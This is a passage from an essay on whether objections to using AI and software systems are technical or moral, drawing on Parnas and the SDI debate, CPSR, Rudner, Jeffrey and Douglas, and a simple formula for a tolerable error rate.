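The point about length answers some critics but not Parnas, who said his argument didn't depend on the program's size. The AT&T example is better evidence against him, because it shows a huge program can work the first time. But AT&T's engineers knew what telephone calls were like, and no enemy was trying to defeat their system with new kinds of call.

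The drafters had political views. The July draft describes SDI as an effort "to end Mutually Assured Destruction", the policy of preventing nuclear war by threatening to retaliate. The same file contains an editing note to delete the phrase. Deleting it would have made the statement look more technical without changing its purpose.

Some evidence bears on Parnas's own motives. The panel paid its members $1,000 a day, and he expected to lose all his military contracts when he spoke out. He remained a consultant to the Navy. By 1987 his views were openly political. Parnas (1987), in *Professor Parnas Strikes Back at the Star-Warriors*, called nuclear weapons "immoral" and said he wanted no more contracts with the US military. But he also said that SDI had opened the eyes of "even the voluntarily blind like myself". This suggests that the episode changed his politics, so he was probably not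 hiding a moral objection in 1985. Even if he had been, his critics would still have needed to explain how to test the software.

He did have a moral reason for speaking publicly. His resignation letter said it was "our duty, as scientists and engineers" to tell the President that they had no technological magic to offer, and he later subtitled an essay on the subject "A Violation of Professional Responsibility". But that reason need not have affected his technical judgement, just as a doctor may feel morally obliged to report a test result without letting morality affect the result.

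### Technical arguments from people with moral aims

Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility (CPSR), which sold copies of Parnas's papers, started from a moral concern. It grew out of a mailing list about nuclear war that ran at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto in 1981. *From closed world discourse to digital utopianism* (Finn and DuPont, 2020) describes an early debate, often led by Lucy Suchman, about whether members should say that military computing was wrong or only that it wouldn't work. Brian Cantwell Smith, the group's first president, wanted to concentrate on technical arguments.

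In practice the group combined a technical claim with a judgement about acceptable risk. In 1984 Smith, Suchman and Severo Ornstein argued that because AI systems may act inappropriately in situations nobody anticipated, people shouldn't use them for decisions with potentially devastating consequences. The premise about unanticipated situations is technical, but the conclusion follows only if one also believes that some risks aren't worth taking, which few people would dispute when the risk is an accidental nuclear war.

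CPSR's technical arguments gave it credibility that other peace groups lacked, but they also tied it to one subject. Finn and DuPont report that arguments about unreliable software became less persuasive after the Cold War. CPSR moved into online civil liberties, and some founders were unhappy with the change. Terry Winograd complained that lawyers were producing most of this work and that it didn't draw on what he knew as a computer scientist. CPSR's membership fell from a peak of about 3,100 in the late 1980s to 2,100 by 1991.

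Experts can also disagree about reliability without any political motive, because their training affects which risks they notice. In *Speaking as scientists*, the historian Rebecca Slayton compares how physicists and computer professionals approached missile defence. The physicists discussed it in terms of simple systems and physical laws, and they reached some agreement. The computer professionals saw a complex system that people would have to build and maintain, and they remained divided between theory and practice. *Who Speaks for Science?*, Kanakia's report of one of Slayton's talks, adds that computer experts' warnings about missile defence were easy to dismiss as pessimism in the 1960s. The experts were more persuasive in the 1980s, when their field had more prestige.

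AI developers face this problem too, since no law of nature determines how often a language model will fail at a new task. Without test results, each side can find a respected expert who agrees with it.

### Rudner, Jeffrey and Douglas on the harm of error

Test results would settle some of these disputes, but someone would still have to decide whether the results were good enough. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that scientists can't avoid this decision:

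1. Accepting and rejecting hypotheses is part of a scientist's work.
2. Evidence never makes a hypothesis completely certain.
3. A scientist who accepts one must therefore decide that the evidence is strong enough.
4. How strong it has to be depends on how bad a mistake would be, in the moral sense.

Rudner compared a drug that might contain a lethal amount of poison with a batch of belt buckles that might be defective. A scientist should demand much stronger evidence before accepting that the drug is safe, even though the statistics work the same way in both cases. The usual 95% confidence level is only a custom, so someone who uses it has also chosen how much risk to accept.

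In *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956), Richard Jeffrey replied that scientists don't have to accept or reject hypotheses. They can report how probable a hypothesis is and leave the decision to the people who will act on it. The same hypothesis may affect many decisions, and no single standard of evidence suits them all. For example, a 1 in 1,000 chance that a medicine is contaminated might be tolerable for a dying patient with no alternative but not for a healthy baby.

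Jeffrey's reply suggests that an AI developer could publish its model's error rates and let each buyer decide whether they are low enough. A hospital with too few nurses and one with plenty could then make different choices using the same figures, and the developer wouldn't have to make a moral judgement for either.

Rudner had anticipated this answer. He wrote that a scientist who reports a probability of 1 in 1,000 is accepting the hypothesis that it is 1 in 1,000, and so still has to decide whether the evidence for that is strong enough. A scientist can report a range without being certain of it, but still has to decide when to stop checking and publish.

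Heather Douglas's *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science* gives a more practical reason for doubting that values can stay out of the figures. It describes a 1978 study in which pathologists looked for tumours in liver slides from rats given dioxin, a toxic chemical. Over the next 14 years, three other groups examined the same slides and reached different conclusions about how many rats had cancer. Calling too many doubtful slides cancerous would lead to needless regulation, while calling too few would leave people exposed. An industry-funded re-examination in the 1990s helped to weaken water standards in Maine.

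Testing an AI system involves similar choices, such as whether a chatbot's advice to get care the same day counts as a miss. A developer can reduce the problem by reporting the error rate under each reasonable scoring rule, so that buyers can see how much the rate depends on the rule.

Error rates are more than opinions. If a model flags 9 of 200 innocent passengers, a pacifist and a general will both count nine errors. Douglas herself insists that evidence and values are different. Her argument applies to doubtful cases, and a good test has few of them.

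### Calculating a tolerable error rate

A simple formula shows how the harm of error determines the threshold. Suppose that each correct action brings a benefit b, each wrong action does a harm h, and a share e of the actions are wrong. The average result of an action is (1 − e)b − eh. This is better than doing nothing only if

e < b / (b + h).

| Harm of a wrong action | Highest tolerable error rate |
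|---|---|
| Equal to the benefit of a correct one | 50% |
| 9 times the benefit | 10% |
| 99 times the benefit | 1% |
| 999 times the benefit | 0.1% |

Suppose a model is wrong in 0.5% of its actions. Someone who thinks a mistake is 99 times as bad as a success is good should want to use it, and someone who thinks it is 999 times as bad should refuse. More testing won't settle their disagreement, because they can agree about every test result and still disagree about how bad a mistake is compared with a success.

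The error rate in the formula is the share of actions that are wrong, not the false positive rate. About 99% of the people the customs model flagged were innocent, so searching them is worthwhile only if the benefit of finding a smuggler is at least about 105 times the harm of searching an innocent person.

The formula also doesn't settle how cautious to be when the error rate is uncertain. Suppose the threshold is 1% and all error rates seem equally likely before testing. After 99 trials without an error, the expected error rate is just below 1%, so a person who cares only about the average result could go ahead. A person who wants 95% confidence that the rate is below 1% would wait for about 300 error-free trials. Rudner would say that choosing between these standards is a value judgement, and here he is clearly right.

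Anyone who shares Sparrow's objection to judging weapons by their results would reject the formula altogether, because it lets benefits to some people make up for harm to others. A developer that calculates a threshold with it has therefore taken a side in a moral dispute, although most people accept this kind of calculation for medicines and road safety.

### When the buyer shouldn't set the threshold alone

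Leaving the reliability threshold to the buyer works well when the buyer suffers from the mistakes. A company that uses a model to sort its own invoices can decide how many errors to accept.

Setting the acceptable error rate by a company's own losses works badly when mistakes harm other people. Suppose each correct decision is worth $100 to the company, and each mistake costs it $900 in compensation and costs the injured person another $9,000 that nobody repays. If the company counts only its own losses, it can tolerate an error rate of 100/(100 + 900), or 10%. If it counts everyone's losses, the threshold falls to 100/(100 + 9,900), or 1%. With a model that is wrong 5% of the time, the company gains an average of $50 per decision while other people lose an average of $450.

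Laws that make the company pay for all the harm would remove this gap, and a regulator that set the threshold could too. Where neither exists, a developer that insists on 1% is protecting people who have no part in the sale, which is a moral reason even though the developer expresses it as an error rate.

The buyer can fairly ask why the developer should speak for these people. A government might add that voters elected it to make such decisions. This is a good argument when the people at risk are its own citizens, but much weaker when they are civilians in another country, who have no vote.

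Publishing reliability figures is also impossible when none exist. Parnas couldn't have given the Pentagon an error rate and let it decide, because he thought no test could produce one.

In *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, Katie Steele reaches a conclusion close to Rudner's with a different argument. In her abstract, she accepts that critics were right to fault his argument, but maintains that scientists who advise governments must, for practical reasons, make value judgements. She relies partly on the difference between private and public decisions.

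### Compared with what?

Supporters of missile defence often complained that its critics demanded perfect software, which nobody can write. The New Atlantis describes that demand as one of the main arguments against the programme. The complaint is fair if the critics would have rejected any defence that let one missile through, but they could reply that Reagan had promised near perfection.

A person judging an AI system can compare it with a perfect system, with the people who do the job now, or with not doing the job at all. Let V be the average value of the alternative. The system is then worth using only if

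e < (b − V) / (b + h).

If the alternative is perfect, V equals b and the tolerable error rate is zero, so no real system can pass. If the alternative is to do nothing, and that leaves things as they are, V is zero and the formula is unchanged. If the alternative is people who make the same kinds of mistake, the system only has to make fewer of those mistakes than the people do.

Suppose a wrong attack is 99 times as bad as a correct one is good, and that soldiers attack the wrong target 5% of the time and a machine 3%. If each correct attack counts as 1, 100 attacks by soldiers are worth 95 − 495, or −400, and 100 by the machine are worth 97 − 297, or −200. The machine does less harm than the soldiers, but not attacking would be better than either.

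A supporter of the machine and an opponent could therefore both cite the 3%. The right comparison depends partly on facts. If the soldiers will attack anyway, replacing them with the machine reduces the harm. If the machine makes attacks so cheap that the army carries out many more, the harm could increase. The right comparison also depends on whether the army should be attacking at all, which is a political question.

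The task also affects which comparison is fair. In the Second World War, according to the Federation of American Scientists, air defences could deter bombers by shooting down only 10% of them. Bombers have to fly repeated raids, and a force that loses 10% of its aircraft on each raid has only about 35% left after ten. A nuclear missile flies only once, so a defence that shot down 10% of missiles would leave a country almost as exposed as having no defence, and worse off if its leaders took more risks because they felt protected.

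### The duty to work within one's competence

Professional codes also make reliability a moral matter. Under the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), members should work only in areas where they are competent, and the US National Society of Professional Engineers has a similar rule. Under the code that the ACM shares with the IEEE Computer Society, which Bowyer quotes, software engineers should approve software only if they have a "well-founded belief that it is safe" and it passes appropriate tests. They should also tell the client promptly if a project is likely to fail.

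An engineer who approves a triage model without good evidence that it works does something wrong even if, by luck, no patient comes to harm. The model's error rate is a technical fact, but it doesn't follow that the reason for refusing is only technical, because the engineer has a moral duty not to approve the model without that evidence. If the engineer refuses and a customer dismisses the refusal as "only technical", the engineer can answer that professional ethics requires it.

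The codes apply to the competence of engineers, not of software, and a brilliant engineer can still build a model that is bad at triage. The codes don't require the engineer to stop building it, only to be honest about what it can do. They also have little legal force, because most programmers in the United States don't need a licence that they could lose.

The duty of competence also limits what an expert should claim. Engineers can say with authority that a model is wrong 3% of the time, but they have no special authority to say that 3% is too much. Parnas respected this limit in the last of his essays. Some colleagues who knew the software was impossible had told him that SDI should continue because it would pay for useful research. He asked whether that was honest, but wrote that he was no expert on moral or political issues and offered no answer.

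That was probably too modest, since nobody needs special qualifications to object to misleading the public for money. An expert can object as an ordinary citizen, as long as listeners can tell where the expertise stops. Similarly, a developer can publish the error rate as a finding and the threshold as its own judgement, with reasons.

### When is it honest to give only the technical reason?

A developer that dislikes a use on moral grounds can still honestly refuse it as unreliable if the technical claim is true and would justify refusal by itself. It can also emphasise that claim because the customer is more likely to accept it. CPSR did this openly. Anyone who read its literature knew that its members feared nuclear war, and could still check their arguments about software.

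If a developer has already decided to refuse regardless of the test results, leading with the technical reason is a pretence. People will then suspect a hidden motive, like the one alleged in the drafts in McCarthy's files, and be less likely to believe what the developer later says about reliability, even when it is true.

Outsiders can look for signs that a developer's reliability objection is really an objection to the use. The developer may tighten its threshold as soon as the model meets it, or set a much stricter threshold than it applies elsewhere. If it lets hospitals use a model that misses 2% of urgent patients but requires an error rate of 0.01% for a border agency, it should be able to explain why a mistake at the border is so much worse. There may be a good explanation, such as that a traveller wrongly sent home could be killed there. If the developer has no explanation, it probably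 objects to the use itself.

The same dishonesty can be used to support a use. The colleagues who wanted SDI's money for other research were willing to let the public believe the software would work, though they didn't believe it themselves. A salesperson who calls a model ready because the company needs the revenue does the same thing.

A developer doesn't have to volunteer every reason for refusing a use. It may want to avoid a public argument about its values, or its managers may disagree about them. But if a customer asks whether the developer would allow the use once the model passed its reliability tests, the developer should answer truthfully, even if the answer is that it doesn't know.
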